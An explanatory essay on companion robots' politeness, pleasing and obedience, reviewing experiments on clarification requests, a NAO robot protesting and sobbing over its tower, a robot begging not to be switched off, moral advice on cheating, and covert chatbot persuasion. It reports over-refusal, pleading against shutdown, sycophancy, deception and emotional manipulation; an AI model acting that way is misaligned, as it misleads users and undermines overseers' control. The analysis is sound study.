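# Should a companion robot always be polite and please its user, even when the user asks for something wrong?

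## What it means for a robot to be polite, to please and to obey

A companion robot has a body and is meant for a lasting social relationship with its user, at home or in care. Paro, a Japanese therapeutic robot shaped like a small harp seal, cries for attention and responds to its name. Hyodol, a soft doll that talks like a seven-year-old Korean grandchild, reminds older people to take their medicine and lets their guardians monitor their movements. About 10,000 of these dolls are in the homes of older South Koreans who live alone. Robots like these have to be welcome in someone's daily life, so it makes sense to make them polite and willing to go along with what people want, even though people sometimes want something wrong.

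Imagine a man who shares a flat with his elderly mother and a robot that can fetch things. While she is asleep he tells it, "Get me forty pounds out of Mum's handbag, and don't mention it to her." The robot answers, "I'm sorry, I'd rather not take money from her bag. Shall I ask her about it when she wakes up?"

His request places three demands on the robot. Politeness concerns how the robot speaks, and whether its words spare the man's feelings. Pleasing concerns what it aims at, in this case his contentment or approval. Obedience concerns what it does, judged here by whether the money leaves the handbag. The robot in the example disobeyed politely and gave a constructive refusal, which is one that offers an acceptable alternative.

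A robot can also comply rudely, at least in the laboratory. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios*, Kaptelinin, Bensch and colleagues (2024) scripted a robot waiter that asked an impatient customer "are you blind?" and then brought the coffee. The 24 students who sat in as fellow customers generally disliked the rude robot, but they commonly found its rudeness fairer when the customer had been rude to it.

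A robot can also please without obeying. It could cheerfully tell the man that the handbag is empty and put on his favourite programme. He would be content and his mother would keep her money, but the robot would have lied to him. A robot can also obey without trying to please anyone, as a cash machine does. Whether a companion robot should always be polite and whether it should always please are therefore separate questions, and they may have different answers.

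### Why designers want courtesy and agreement

The case for making robots polite is mostly practical. In their review of earlier experiments, Kaptelinin and colleagues report that people enjoy and trust polite robots more, find polite robot guards less intimidating, and are more willing to let a polite robot pass in a crowd or enter a lift first. The results are more mixed when a robot tries to get people to do their own tasks. One study found that patients followed healthcare advice more often when a robot combined direct speech with polite gestures, but polite robots were no better than other robots at encouraging people through tiring or boring tasks.

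Most of those robots were in roles such as guard or receptionist. *Exploratory evaluation of politeness in human-robot interaction* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2021) reports a small experiment on a household task, in which a robotic arm laid a table for 30 engineering students and 20 adults aged 66 to 89. The students' average satisfaction rose from 2.22 out of 5 with the plain version to 4.20 with the polite one, and their average trust rose from 3.58 to 4.33. Among the older adults the differences were small and not statistically significant, and only half of them noticed any difference between the versions. This weaker result matters because older people are a large part of the market for companion robots.

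The polite arm also did more than speak nicely. It asked when to lay the table and which utensils to bring, and it offered to change them afterwards, while the plain version simply put down the dairy set. The students may have been rewarding a robot that did what they wanted as much as one that was courteous. (The researchers themselves concede that the one-way communication in the plain version may have tilted the result.)

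A robot that pleases its user has commercial and social advantages. The makers of Lovot, a warm, wheeled Japanese robot that behaves somewhat like a baby or a pet, say that its only purpose is "to make you happy". If a companion robot annoys its owner, the owner stops using it, and its maker gets no repeat business. The philosopher Alistair Isaac told Gizmodo in 2017 that robots able to compliment our hair, or go along with the boss for the sake of the team, will come to seem more like us, and that this will help people and robots work together.

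In a person, moral integrity means roughly holding to one's values when it would be easier or more agreeable to drop them. Nobody has settled whether a robot has values, or any inner life at all, but one way around this is to look at its conduct. Jackson and Williams, two computer scientists at the Colorado School of Mines, argue that people naturally perceive robots as moral agents, and that robots able to talk should therefore follow human moral norms and make their intention to do so clear. On that reading, a robot has integrity if it behaves well under pressure and makes clear which norms it follows, whether or not it has an inner life.

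When the interviewer worried about robots that lie without being conscious, Isaac replied that consciousness matters to honesty only because of the functions it performs, such as weighing right and wrong or simulating empathy. He argued that a robot with some component that performed the same functions would be just as safe, or as scary, as a human liar.

That seems right but incomplete, because a robot's component has an owner. Embodied, which made Moxie, a companion robot for autistic children, went out of business in 2024. Its last update allowed the robots to run on other people's software, and the open-source replacement that followed left out the child-safety filters. If a robot has integrity in the behavioural sense, whoever maintains its software can remove it, which is not usually true of a friend's integrity.

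### Face and the four strategies

Robot designers who want a precise idea of politeness most often use the theory of the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, which starts from face, the self-image that a person tries to keep up in company. eLanguages' *social interaction and face*, a teaching page, quotes their 1987 definitions. Negative face is the want of every competent adult that his actions be "unimpeded by others", or the wish to be free from imposition. Positive face is the want that his wants be "desirable to at least some others", or the wish to be approved of. The face threat of an utterance is how much it damages either wish. An order threatens negative face and a criticism threatens positive face, and much ordinary talk does one or the other without ill will.

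Brown and Levinson describe four ways of going ahead with a face-threatening act. Suppose a robot needs its user to lift her feet so it can sweep under the chair.

- Bald on record: "Lift your feet." The robot does nothing to soften the request. This need not be rude, and for "Watch out!" it is the only sensible choice.
- Positive politeness: "You've found the cosiest spot in the house! Let's get it clean. Feet up?" The warmth and the shared purpose look after her wish for approval.
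- Negative politeness: "Sorry to disturb you, but could you possibly lift your feet for a moment?" The apology and the question look after her wish to be left in peace.
- Off record: "There are a lot of crumbs under that chair." The robot only hints, and she can take the hint or ignore it.

A speaker can also let the matter drop, in which case the crumbs stay.

In Brown and Levinson's account, how much a speaker softens their words depends on a rough sum, W = D + P + R. W is the weight of the face threat, D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much their culture regards the act as an imposition. As W grows, the speaker moves from bald speech, through the two kinds of politeness, to hints and finally silence.

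In the handbag example, D is small because the man and the robot live together, and P is large because he gives the orders. R is also large, because by refusing on moral grounds the robot implies that he is stealing. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) argues more generally that calling out a wrong threatens the wrongdoer's positive face, by making him look bad in front of others, and his negative face, by seeming to control what he does.

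A robot that followed only the sum would speak more gently the worse the request was, because a more serious accusation is a greater insult. Proportionality, which means matching the harshness of a refusal to the seriousness of the wrong requested, calls for the opposite. Hints are especially risky here. If the robot only remarks that the man's mother likes to count her money, he may not realise that it has refused. Brown and Levinson set out to explain how people avoid giving offence, so a designer has to look elsewhere to decide when some offence is justified.

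Some researchers in human-computer interaction find "face" too strong a notion for people's dealings with a computer. They prefer to combine the linguist Robin Lakoff's rules (don't impose, give options, be friendly) with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for efficient conversation (be truthful, relevant and clear, and say enough but not too much). Kaptelinin and colleagues accept that face may be too strong a notion for websites but think it suits social robots better. They are probably right about companion robots, because a refusal from a robot that greets you by name every morning might embarrass you, while a website that declines a payment rarely embarrasses anybody.

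### Standing norms and ulterior motives

People expect ordinary conversation to follow several rules, such as being polite, truthful, brief and relevant. Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell call such rules standing norms. These norms often conflict. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac imagine a man who asks a loyal friend whether he is a great singer. The friend puts politeness above truthfulness and tells him he is the best. The man then goes to a televised audition, where the judges laugh until they cry.

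The two authors suggest that a computer could represent the norms as a ranked list of goals and look for the utterance that satisfies as many of them as possible. They call a goal that ranks above the whole list an ulterior motive. Their stock example is a used-car salesman who ranks selling the car above telling the truth. An ulterior motive overrides the norms, though it may well involve using them, as when the salesman is charming.

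Isaac and Bridewell (2014) had already stated the idea more technically in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*. Every agent in their framework has certain "ethical goals" by default, including a goal T of stating a proposition P only if the agent believes P. An ordinary goal X can override T, and X is then ulterior in the sense that it lies beyond the norms of conversation, though it need not be secret or wicked.

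Pandering, one of their categories, closely fits the pleasing robot. It means telling listeners what they want to hear so that they will think better of the speaker, without caring whether it is true. The panderer may believe the statement, disbelieve it or have no idea whether it is true. A robot that praises its user's cooking could therefore be pandering even when the dinner is good, because the fault lies in the goal behind the praise. Chatbot researchers use a related term, sycophancy, for telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

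If the robot lies about the empty handbag to protect the mother, it has an ulterior motive too. In Isaac and Bridewell's framework, that goal has the same role as a manufacturer's wish to keep the user hooked. The framework can represent which goal took priority, but deciding which one should take priority requires a moral argument.

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) makes part of that argument by describing "superseding norms", such as supporting a depressed friend, which can justify breaking a standing norm. It adds that when two norms conflict, any resolution violates one of them and may reduce trust. In the experiment, 498 people each read one of three short stories about a deceptive robot. On the whole, they approved of the robot that misrepresented a fact about the world, and they disapproved most of the one that concealed one of its own abilities. Living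 with such a robot might change these reactions, but they suggest that people do not expect a robot to put honesty above everything else.

### Asimov's exception and the question of who is harmed

The familiar picture of an obedient robot with limits comes from Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". Under his First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two.

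Asimov's laws contain no rule about being polite, pleasing anyone or telling the truth. In the Gizmodo interview, Isaac illustrated the lack of a rule about truthfulness with a murderer who orders a robot to reveal where his intended victim is. A robot that cannot lie can at best keep quiet, while one that can lie may send him the wrong way.

The laws are a crude guide to everyday requests. They do not settle whether losing forty pounds counts as harm. They also treat all human beings alike, so a robot must refuse an order that would hurt the person giving it, just as it must refuse one that would hurt a neighbour. It must obey an order that would damage only itself, because self-protection comes last.

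It helps to separate what Asimov ran together and to ask, of any questionable request, who would be harmed.

Sometimes the person affected is someone other than the user, like the mother with the handbag. The user's wishes then carry little weight, because he cannot consent for her.

Sometimes a request puts the user himself at risk, as when he asks for a third whisky on top of his sleeping pills or tells the robot to stop reminding him about his tablets. A refusal would protect him, but it would also overrule an adult in his own home.

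Sometimes the robot is the only one the user could be wronging, as when the user insults it or makes sexual demands of it. People dispute whether a robot can be wronged, so the objections tend to concern humans, such as what the habit does to the user or to a child who is listening.

Some requests belong to more than one group. If the man who stops taking his tablets is also his mother's carer, she may suffer too. The robot may also misjudge the facts. If the mother had told her son that morning to take forty pounds for the shopping, the robot's polite refusal was an over-refusal, the refusal of an acceptable request. Engineers have tried to list the conditions a command should meet before a robot accepts it, but the robot still has to find out whether they are met.

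When a request really is wrong, one view is that a companion robot should stay polite and do as the user asks, since it is the user's companion. The opposing view is that it should refuse and, if the wrong is serious enough, stop being polite and rebuke the user for asking, as a good friend would.

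## The robot that asked which computer to knock over

A robot can seem to go along with a bad request just by asking for details. Jackson and Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested how such a question affects the people who hear it. In their 2019 experiment, a person asked Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, to knock over "the computer". There were two computers in the room, so Pepper asked which one.

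### What the participants saw

The online participants first read that robots should behave ethically and should not, for example, deliberately damage other people's property. They then watched a fifteen-second video in which a person greeted Pepper and asked whether Dan's experiment was still running. Pepper said it had been running all night and pointed to one of the two computers, so viewers knew the equipment mattered to somebody.

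Participants then used a scale from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible) to rate how morally permissible the robot would think it was to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible they themselves thought it would be.

Each person then watched one of two versions, assigned at random, of a second, ten-second video. In one, the person said "Please knock over the computer" and Pepper asked whether it should knock over "the one on the left or the one on the right". In the control version, both speakers said "inspect" instead of "knock over". The video stopped there, and everyone answered the same two questions again.

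Jackson and Williams recruited 60 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They excluded two who could not pick out the robot they had just watched, leaving 29 people in each group. Before the second video, participants clearly disapproved of knocking over a computer (their average rating was probably between 1.8 and 2.6) and mostly expected the robot to disapprove too. Afterwards, both ratings rose more in the "knock over" group than in the "inspect" group. The gap was about one standard deviation, which researchers usually call a large effect. The estimate is rough because the study was small, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

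Jackson and Williams report the strength of their evidence as Bayes factors: 331.1 for the robot's supposed view and 309.6 for the participants' own view. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the same data:

BF = P(data | there is a difference) / P(data | there is no difference)

A factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis. A factor of 331.1 means that these results were about 331 times as probable with a real difference between the two groups as without one. Multiplying the factor by a reader's earlier odds gives their new odds. A sceptic who put the odds at 20 to 1 against any difference should now put them at about 17 to 1 in favour of one. By convention, a factor above 100 counts as decisive.

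The Bayes factor here gives strong evidence that the two groups came to differ, but it does not measure the size of the difference. It also depends partly on which effect sizes the researchers treated as likely before they saw the data. Nor does it identify the cause, which could be anything that differed between the two videos.

### The earlier studies on paper

Two text-only studies came first. Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, asked 47 people to imagine a robot with some basic ethical training and two important laboratory computers in front of it. The participants then imagined telling it to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask which one. They gave these average ratings, again out of 7:

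| Question | Before | After | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it permissible for the robot to destroy one? | 2.38 | 3.83 | 1069 |
| Would the robot think it permissible? | 3.13 | 4.62 | 1319 |
| Would the robot comply? | 4.15 | 5.17 | 1099 |

After the robot's question, the average answer was still slightly on the disapproving side of the midpoint. The answers about permissibility also became more spread out (their standard deviation rose from 1.85 to 2.38), which suggests that some people changed their minds a lot and others hardly at all.

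This first study had no control group. People who answer the same question twice, with one short event in between, may assume that the event should change their answer. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, therefore added the "inspect" version and tested both versions on 60 new people. The difference remained, with Bayes factors of 9,397.6 for the view participants attributed to the robot and 106.8 for their own.

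The 2019 videos served as a partial replication of the text study, with a visible robot. When Jackson and Williams used the effect from the text study as their prediction, the new data gave Bayes factors of 1,773.8 and 2,103.5 in its favour. The two groups shifted by similar amounts, even though the readers had imagined giving the order themselves and the viewers had watched somebody else give it. Overhearing such an exchange may therefore be enough to cause the shift, which would matter in a home with children, though the researchers say this needs its own study.

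### Why the software asks before it checks

The experimenters scripted Pepper's question, but existing software really does produce questions like it. Their main example is DIARC, a robot architecture that combines language, planning and a simple form of moral reasoning. To their knowledge it was the only one that could both check a command against moral rules and ask for clarification. Before they changed it, it handled a spoken command roughly like this:

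1. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text, and a parser turns the text into a logical formula.
2. Another component works out what the speaker is trying to do. "Can you get the ball?", for instance, is normally a request and not a question about ability.
3. The software tries to match each phrase, such as "the computer", to one particular object.
4. If it finds exactly one match, the command goes on to a goal manager, which checks whether obeying would involve a forbidden action or lead to a forbidden state.
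5. If it finds several matches, the software asks at once which one the speaker meant. The moral check has to wait for the answer.

This order saves time and is harmless when the choice is between a red mug and a blue one. But a robot whose rules forbid it to damage any computer can still ask its user which computer to damage. It sounds willing because one component runs before another, not because it is programmed to please anyone.

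Listeners have good reason to take the question as a sign that the robot is willing to comply. Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, explain this with Grice's maxims. A cooperative speaker asks only for information that is relevant and needed. If the robot is going to refuse no matter which computer the person names, it doesn't need the answer. A listener who assumes the robot is cooperative will therefore conclude that it intends to knock one over.

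Refusing at the next step does not fully undo this. In one of their examples, a person tells a robot to punch "the student", and the robot asks whether that means Alice or Bob. The person says Alice, and the robot replies that it cannot punch Alice because that is forbidden, which leaves open whether it would punch Bob.

The question is also considerate by ordinary standards, since it leaves the choice to the user. That is a problem here because the robot is asking the user how to do something it should not do at all.

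### Was it the question or the request?

The two 2019 videos differed in both the robot's question and the person's request. Nobody in the control group heard a person ask for a computer to be knocked over. Jackson and Williams accept that the request alone might have caused the shift, or that people may have got used to the idea after encountering it several times.

The first of these explanations is quite plausible. The person in the video was polite, seemed to belong in the laboratory and knew about Dan's experiment. When someone like that calmly asks a robot to knock over a computer, viewers may well assume that the computer is broken or that the fall is part of a test. Jackson (2022), in *Agency and Influence*, a doctoral thesis that brings these studies together, counters that participants had firmly disapproved at the start. But they gave those first answers before they heard the request,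 so it may still have changed their minds. The thesis mentions a design that would settle the matter by asking the first round of questions after the person's request but before the robot's reply.

Some independent evidence suggests that other people's conduct matters in such settings. In *If you cheat I cheat*, college students worked on a sorting task with a robot, and those who had been exposed to cheating on the task were more likely to cheat themselves.

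It is also unclear what the participants changed their minds about. They may have decided that the computers must be worthless, in which case they may still object to destroying valuable property as strongly as before. Or they may have changed their moral views and decided that wrecking useful equipment is not so bad. Either change would produce a higher rating. Jackson and Williams raise the first possibility, and also suggest that viewers may have assumed the robot's maker had a good reason for allowing it to knock things over. They think the best way to find out would be to interview people who have met the robot in person. They therefore limit their claim to norms "within the current context", but even that may be too strong if participants mostly changed their beliefs about the facts.

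The participants also never saw the refusal that would normally end the exchange. A robot with a working moral check would have refused as soon as the person said "the left one". Jackson and Williams expect a refusal to reduce the effect but not remove it, though they have not tested this.

Finally, all the evidence consists of ratings that people gave within minutes. The first text study took 4.2 minutes on average. Nobody had an opportunity to damage anything, and nobody answered the questions again a week later. In 2022, Jackson still listed behaviour and persistence as future work. No study since then seems to have tested either, or to have rerun the computer experiment with the first questions moved. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* nevertheless cites the 2018 and 2019 studies for the claim that robots can exert moral influence over human systems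 of norms, which a few minutes of ratings cannot establish.

The closest tests of behaviour concern advice, and their results differ. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) gave people a chance to cheat in a die-rolling game. Some players first received moral advice in favour of honesty from a person or a small humanoid robot called NAO. One kind of advice, based on the Confucian idea that duties come with a person's roles, reduced cheating when a human gave it, but no advice from the robot did. If a robot's direct advice doesn't make people more honest, it is harder to believe that a robot can persuade them to abandon their principles by asking about left and right.

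However, it may be easier to influence people badly than well. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* describes experiments in which people read advice, written by humans or by an algorithm, before deciding whether to be dishonest for money. The results suggest that algorithmic advisers can increase unethical behaviour. A willing robot could give someone who is already tempted a welcome excuse. But these algorithmic advisers had no bodies, and written advice influences people much more directly than a question about which computer to knock over.

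### Checking each meaning first

Jackson and Williams's remedy is to run the moral check before the robot asks anything. Their method, which they built into DIARC, starts with the set of things the user might have meant and tests each of them:

1. The software makes a temporary copy of the robot's knowledge of the world, so that it can try out an action without consequences.
2. In this copy it looks for a series of actions that would achieve what the user may have meant. It checks that no action in the series is forbidden, that none leads to a forbidden state, and that the robot could actually perform them.
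3. If the possible meaning passes, it goes on a list of acceptable meanings. If it fails, the software sets it aside and records the reason.

The robot's reply depends on how many acceptable meanings are left. If there are two or more, it asks the user to choose among them and does not mention the rest. If there is only one, it says it assumes the user meant that one and acts on it. If there are none, it explains why it cannot do any of the things the user might have meant.

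Suppose a user says "Get the vase" in a room with a plastic vase and a fragile one, and the robot's rules forbid it to fetch the fragile vase, perhaps because the robot might drop it. The software first simulates fetching the plastic vase and finds nothing wrong. It then simulates fetching the fragile one, reaches a forbidden state and records the reason. Since only one acceptable meaning remains, the robot says it is assuming that the user wants the plastic vase, adds that it cannot get the fragile one "because it requires a forbidden state", and goes to fetch the plastic one. If the user had said "Destroy the vase", neither meaning would have been acceptable, and the robot would have refused both.

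The robot's assumption can be wrong, since the user may have meant a third vase that the robot could not see. Jackson and Williams accept this risk because the robot has at least checked that what it is about to do is permissible, and they suggest asking for confirmation where a mistake would be serious. Very vague commands are harder to handle. In an earlier paper of the same title, Jackson and Williams (2020) point out that "Take the thing to the place" could have thousands of meanings, too many to simulate. They suggest that the robot might check two or three of the most likely meanings and ask about those, while letting the user say they meant something else.

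To evaluate the method, Jackson and Williams showed 80 people one of two videos. In both, a person arrives at an office, learns from Pepper that nobody else is in, decides that working alone deserves a bonus, and asks the robot to steal "the cash box". There is a green one and a red one. In the first version Pepper asks which of them to steal, as the old software would. In the second it uses the sentence that the new method generated, which says that it believes it cannot steal either box because "'steal' is forbidden action". All four differences that the researchers had predicted appeared:

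| The second version, compared with the first | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| Viewers thought the robot would find the theft less permissible | 12,924.4 |
| Viewers rated the robot's response as more appropriate | 7,691.4 |
| Viewers rated the robot as more intelligent | 797.6 |
| Viewers themselves found the theft less permissible | 18.7 |

This is a better test of the original idea than the 2019 experiment in one respect, because the person made the same request in both videos, so the request cannot explain the differences. But it does not show which reply caused them, because no group heard the request without a reply. The question may have made theft seem more acceptable, or the refusal may have made it seem less acceptable. Jackson and Williams allow for both possibilities when they write that their method reinforced the norm or at least avoided weakening it.

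The evidence in the last row of the table is also much weaker than in the others. The sceptic who started at 20 to 1 against would end up at roughly even odds that the robot's reply affected viewers' own moral judgments, but almost certain that it affected what they thought of the robot. In a later experiment by the same researchers, involving a wallet, the robot's reply had no effect on what people judged permissible. So there is fairly good evidence that a robot looks willing when it asks which computer to knock over, but much weaker evidence that its question makes people more tolerant of knocking computers over.

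The first finding is reason enough for a companion robot to check whether a request is wrong before asking for details. If the robot seems willing to steal, the user may waste time trying to get it to, and a relative who overhears may stop trusting it. The robot can still be courteous. For example, Jackson and Williams planned to study the reply "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" This question draws attention to the problem with the request instead of helping to carry it out.

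The method can only catch actions that somebody has told the robot to avoid. In the cash box video, the person used the word "steal", which was on the list of forbidden actions. The man who wants forty pounds out of his mother's handbag says "get", and his robot is meant to fetch things. If there were two handbags in the hall and nobody had listed taking her money as forbidden, both meanings of his request would pass the check, and the robot would politely ask him which bag he meant.

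## The robot that protested against knocking down its tower

A user who gets a refusal can ask again. In 2014 Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, two roboticists at Tufts University in Massachusetts, published an experiment on what people do when a robot objects to an order. A small humanoid robot called NAO built a tower out of drinks cans, then protested when a person told it to knock the tower down.

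### Three towers of cans

In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz describe the procedure in detail and repeat it with 42 students. The students thought they were testing a system for giving robots spoken commands. The room held a red, a yellow and a blue tower. While each student waited, the robot put the last can on the red tower, acted proud and introduced itself. When the experimenter picked up the robot to move it, it waved goodbye and asked them to be careful around its tower.

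The student had to order the robot to knock down at least one tower, and had heard that knocking down more would make a better test. When ordered to knock down the yellow or blue tower, the robot walked straight through it. At the first order to knock down the red tower, the robot replied that it had only just built it. At the second, it pleaded that it had worked really hard on it. At the third, it said "Please, no", knelt, put its head in its hands and made sobbing noises. At the fourth, it shuffled over with its head down and knocked the tower over, sobbing before and after. The student could end the session at any time by saying "We're done."

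In the original experiment, every participant had the robot knock down the red tower when it did not protest, but about half spared the tower when it did. In the repeat, 8 of the 21 students who heard spoken protests spared it. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) estimate that across the whole series, roughly a third to a half of participants stopped before the robot ran out of refusals.

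At first, nearly everyone responded to the robot's refusal by sending it to another tower rather than arguing, unless they had left the red tower until last. In the repeat, 29 students switched towers after a protest, but 13 of them later had it knock down the red tower.

### Changing the robot

The researchers also tried two changes to the robot, and neither made much difference to the effect. In one version, the robot that received the order had not built the tower, so it was objecting on another robot's behalf. In another, they replaced NAO with a Create, a low, round machine that looks like a robot vacuum cleaner.

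The repeat with 42 students tested whether the robot's protests had to be spoken. For half of the students, the same protests appeared as text on a laptop, with a beep for each message and a sad face made of punctuation marks in place of the sobbing. Of these 21 students, 11 spared the tower, compared with 8 of the 21 who heard the robot speak. The difference was not statistically significant.

These groups are too small to show that a voice makes no difference. Given these results, the share of people who knock the tower down could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 percentage points lower with speech than with text to about 45 points higher. Briggs and colleagues conclude that speech probably makes people slightly more hesitant, but in their own counts, a larger share of people knocked the tower down with speech than with text.

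Of the six students who heard the robot speak and explained why they had left a tower standing, four mentioned its emotional display and two its reluctance. In the text group, 10 of the 11 who explained themselves cited the robot's reluctance, and only one mentioned its crying posture. People don't always judge their own motives well, and the text group still saw the robot kneel with its head in its hands, but the answers suggest that a robot may be able to stop people by making its objection clear, without displaying much grief.

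### How much a spared tower proves

The experiments give good evidence that a robot's protest can stop some people, since everyone knocked down the tower when the robot did not protest. They did not test whether a robot can tell when to protest, because an experimenter outside the room listened to the students and controlled the robot remotely, and its objections came from a script.

A student also lost nothing by sparing the red tower, because they could still complete the task with the other two. The man who wants forty pounds from his mother's handbag has a stronger reason to persist when the robot objects.

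It is also doubtful that the order was wrong. Briggs and Scheutz propose that a robot check five things before accepting an order: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it is free to do it now, whether its role obliges it to obey this person, and whether the action would break a norm. Knocking over cans was the task in this test, so the order seems to pass all five checks. The robot's protest was arguably an over-refusal, but it still worked on many people. Because a protest can stop even a harmless order, it is useful only if the robot has good judgment, and is otherwise a nuisance.

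In a well-known later experiment, reported in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...* (2018), 85 people each spent time with a NAO, and then a voice over a loudspeaker told them they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to do so and said it was scared, in words quoted in The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018). According to the World Economic Forum (2018), 13 people left it on after its plea. That is about 30 per cent of the 43 who heard it, close to the lower end of the range for the towers.

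The loudspeaker only gave permission, and a robot's pleading seems to count for much less when a person in charge insists. Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots* describes a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck, a researcher in human-robot interaction. A talking, cat-like robot begged for its life while a scientist stood by and made participants switch it off, which all of them eventually did.

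### Giving way to reasons or to repetition

The tower robot obeyed the fourth order although the student had given it no new reason to. That was convenient for the experiment, but it would be a bad rule for a companion robot. Someone who lives with a robot has months to discover that its "no" expires after three refusals, and would then have every reason to repeat a bad request. Each participant had only one session, so the experiments cannot show how quickly people would learn this. (Those who gave up early never found out that one more order might have been enough.)

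Briggs and colleagues offer a better model in their rewriting of "Runaround", Asimov's story about Speedy, a robot on Mercury. In their version, Speedy refuses to collect selenium because caustic vapours might damage the robot. An engineer explains that without the selenium the crew cannot restore power and may die. Speedy agrees to go because this new fact changes what it ought to do.

A companion robot could likewise treat a repeated order as a reason to ask whether it has missed something. If the man says that his mother told him to take the money for shopping, the robot can check with her. If he only says "Get it" more loudly, nothing relevant has changed. A user could still lie, so the robot would need to be more careful about accepting an excuse when the possible harm is greater.

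A robot that never gives way is also a problem, because it may be wrong. Someone with the right authority should be able to correct it, but the person making a suspicious request often lacks that authority.

### Sobs without sorrow

NAO had no feelings, so losing its tower could not upset it. Its sobs were designed to make the participant reluctant to continue. This looks like manipulation, which means trying to change what people do by influencing their feelings instead of giving them a good reason.

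Adults know that a plastic robot does not suffer, but its sobbing can still make them feel guilty and change what they do. Marieke Wieringa, who studied violence against robots for a doctorate at Radboud University in the Netherlands, found that people feel guiltier about mistreating a robot when it feigns distress. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* describes one of her experiments, in which people were willing to shake a silent robot but preferred a boring task once the robot cried out.

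A stronger reply is that the robot's display of distress may reflect a real concern. The tower might belong to someone who would be upset to lose it, and a sob may convey that faster than an explanation. A smoke alarm also warns people without feeling fear, and they don't consider it insincere.

That comparison works only if the robot's signal draws attention to the actual danger, as a smoke alarm does to a fire. A robot that sobbed over the forty pounds would encourage the son to feel sorry for the robot, which loses nothing, when he should be thinking about his mother. It would be more honest for the robot to say that the money is hers. If the students in the text group described their reasons accurately, plain reluctance may also work about as well as sobbing.

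Briggs and colleagues themselves object to a related trick, in which a robot appears to accept a bad request but never carries it out. They warn that this raises questions about deception, gives people a false picture of the robot and may make them trust it less once they find out. Pretended grief raises much the same problems. In Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot*, Wieringa also warns that companies may find a way to make money from emotional manipulation by robots. For example, a company could use the sobbing that protects a tower to discourage owners from cancelling a subscription.

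### Advice about cheating

A robot could also make a moral argument instead of crying. Kim, Wen and colleagues have tested this repeatedly, mostly with a game in which players gain by lying. The result mentioned earlier, in which a human's advice reduced cheating but a robot's did not, comes from this research.

*Robots as Moral Advisors* analysed the answers of 199 Americans who threw a virtual die on a separate website and reported their first throw. A one paid 10 cents, and each higher number paid 20 cents more, up to 90 cents for a five. A six paid nothing. The researchers could not see the throws, but only about 17 per cent of honest players should report a five, so any large excess must come from cheating.

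Before the game, a NAO robot in a video gave some players one of three kinds of advice. The last column of the table estimates how many of the players who didn't throw a five claimed they had, assuming that one player in six threw one.

| The robot's advice | Players who claimed a five | Estimated false claims among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 51 (35%) | 22% |
| Cheating is morally wrong | 20 of 53 (38%) | 25% |
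| Cheating will make you a cheater | 23 of 48 (48%) | 38% |
| A good member of the community would not cheat at others' expense | 20 of 47 (43%) | 31% |

People cheated in every group, and none of the groups that received advice differed significantly from the group that received none. There was somewhat more cheating after advice, but that could easily be due to chance. The robot had already told everyone, including the group without advice, that cheating would leave less money for the next player, so the experiment tested whether a second moral message added anything to the first.

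In three larger studies with 1,693 people in total, Kim and colleagues found no sign that a robot's advice reduced cheating, even when they introduced it as a robot with moral capacities. People who saw the robot as more morally capable were more likely to cheat. The researchers suggest reactance, the urge to push back when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom. That may be right, but the finding is a correlation, because the researchers did not control how morally capable each person found the robot.

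The one encouraging result comes from an in-person experiment. In *The impact of different ethical frameworks underlying a robot's advice*, Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023) gave 61 students nine tickets each in a lottery for a 50-dollar gift card. A Pepper robot then told them about a charity for students at their university and urged them to donate some tickets. The median donation was four tickets when the robot appealed to a general duty to help people in need, and seven when it appealed to the students' role as friends and fellow students.

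The evidence for this difference is weak. The p-value was 0.048 on a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted. A two-tailed test would roughly double that value, putting it above the usual threshold of 0.05. Every student received some kind of advice, so the experiment cannot show that either appeal worked better than no advice.

A robot may encourage honesty more by keeping quiet. In one study in Petisca's doctoral thesis, a robot that only looked at people discouraged cheating, while one that made small talk did not, perhaps because people felt watched by the silent robot. Feeling watched is an uncomfortable reason to behave well at home, though.

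Protest probably looks more effective than advice partly because the tasks were different. The students lost nothing by sparing the tower, while honesty in the die game could cost players up to 90 cents. The students also needed the robot to knock the tower down, whereas the players could cheat without a robot's help. A companion robot that refuses to fetch the money takes no part in the theft, even if it persuades nobody, but the son can still take the money from the handbag himself.

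### Arguing in the open

A robot could try to change its user's mind by arguing openly or by quietly steering the conversation over several weeks. In the best recent comparison of these approaches, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one version covertly argued against its users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version for eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

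The covert version shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. These shifts correspond to changes of roughly 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of 1,500 dollars a month.

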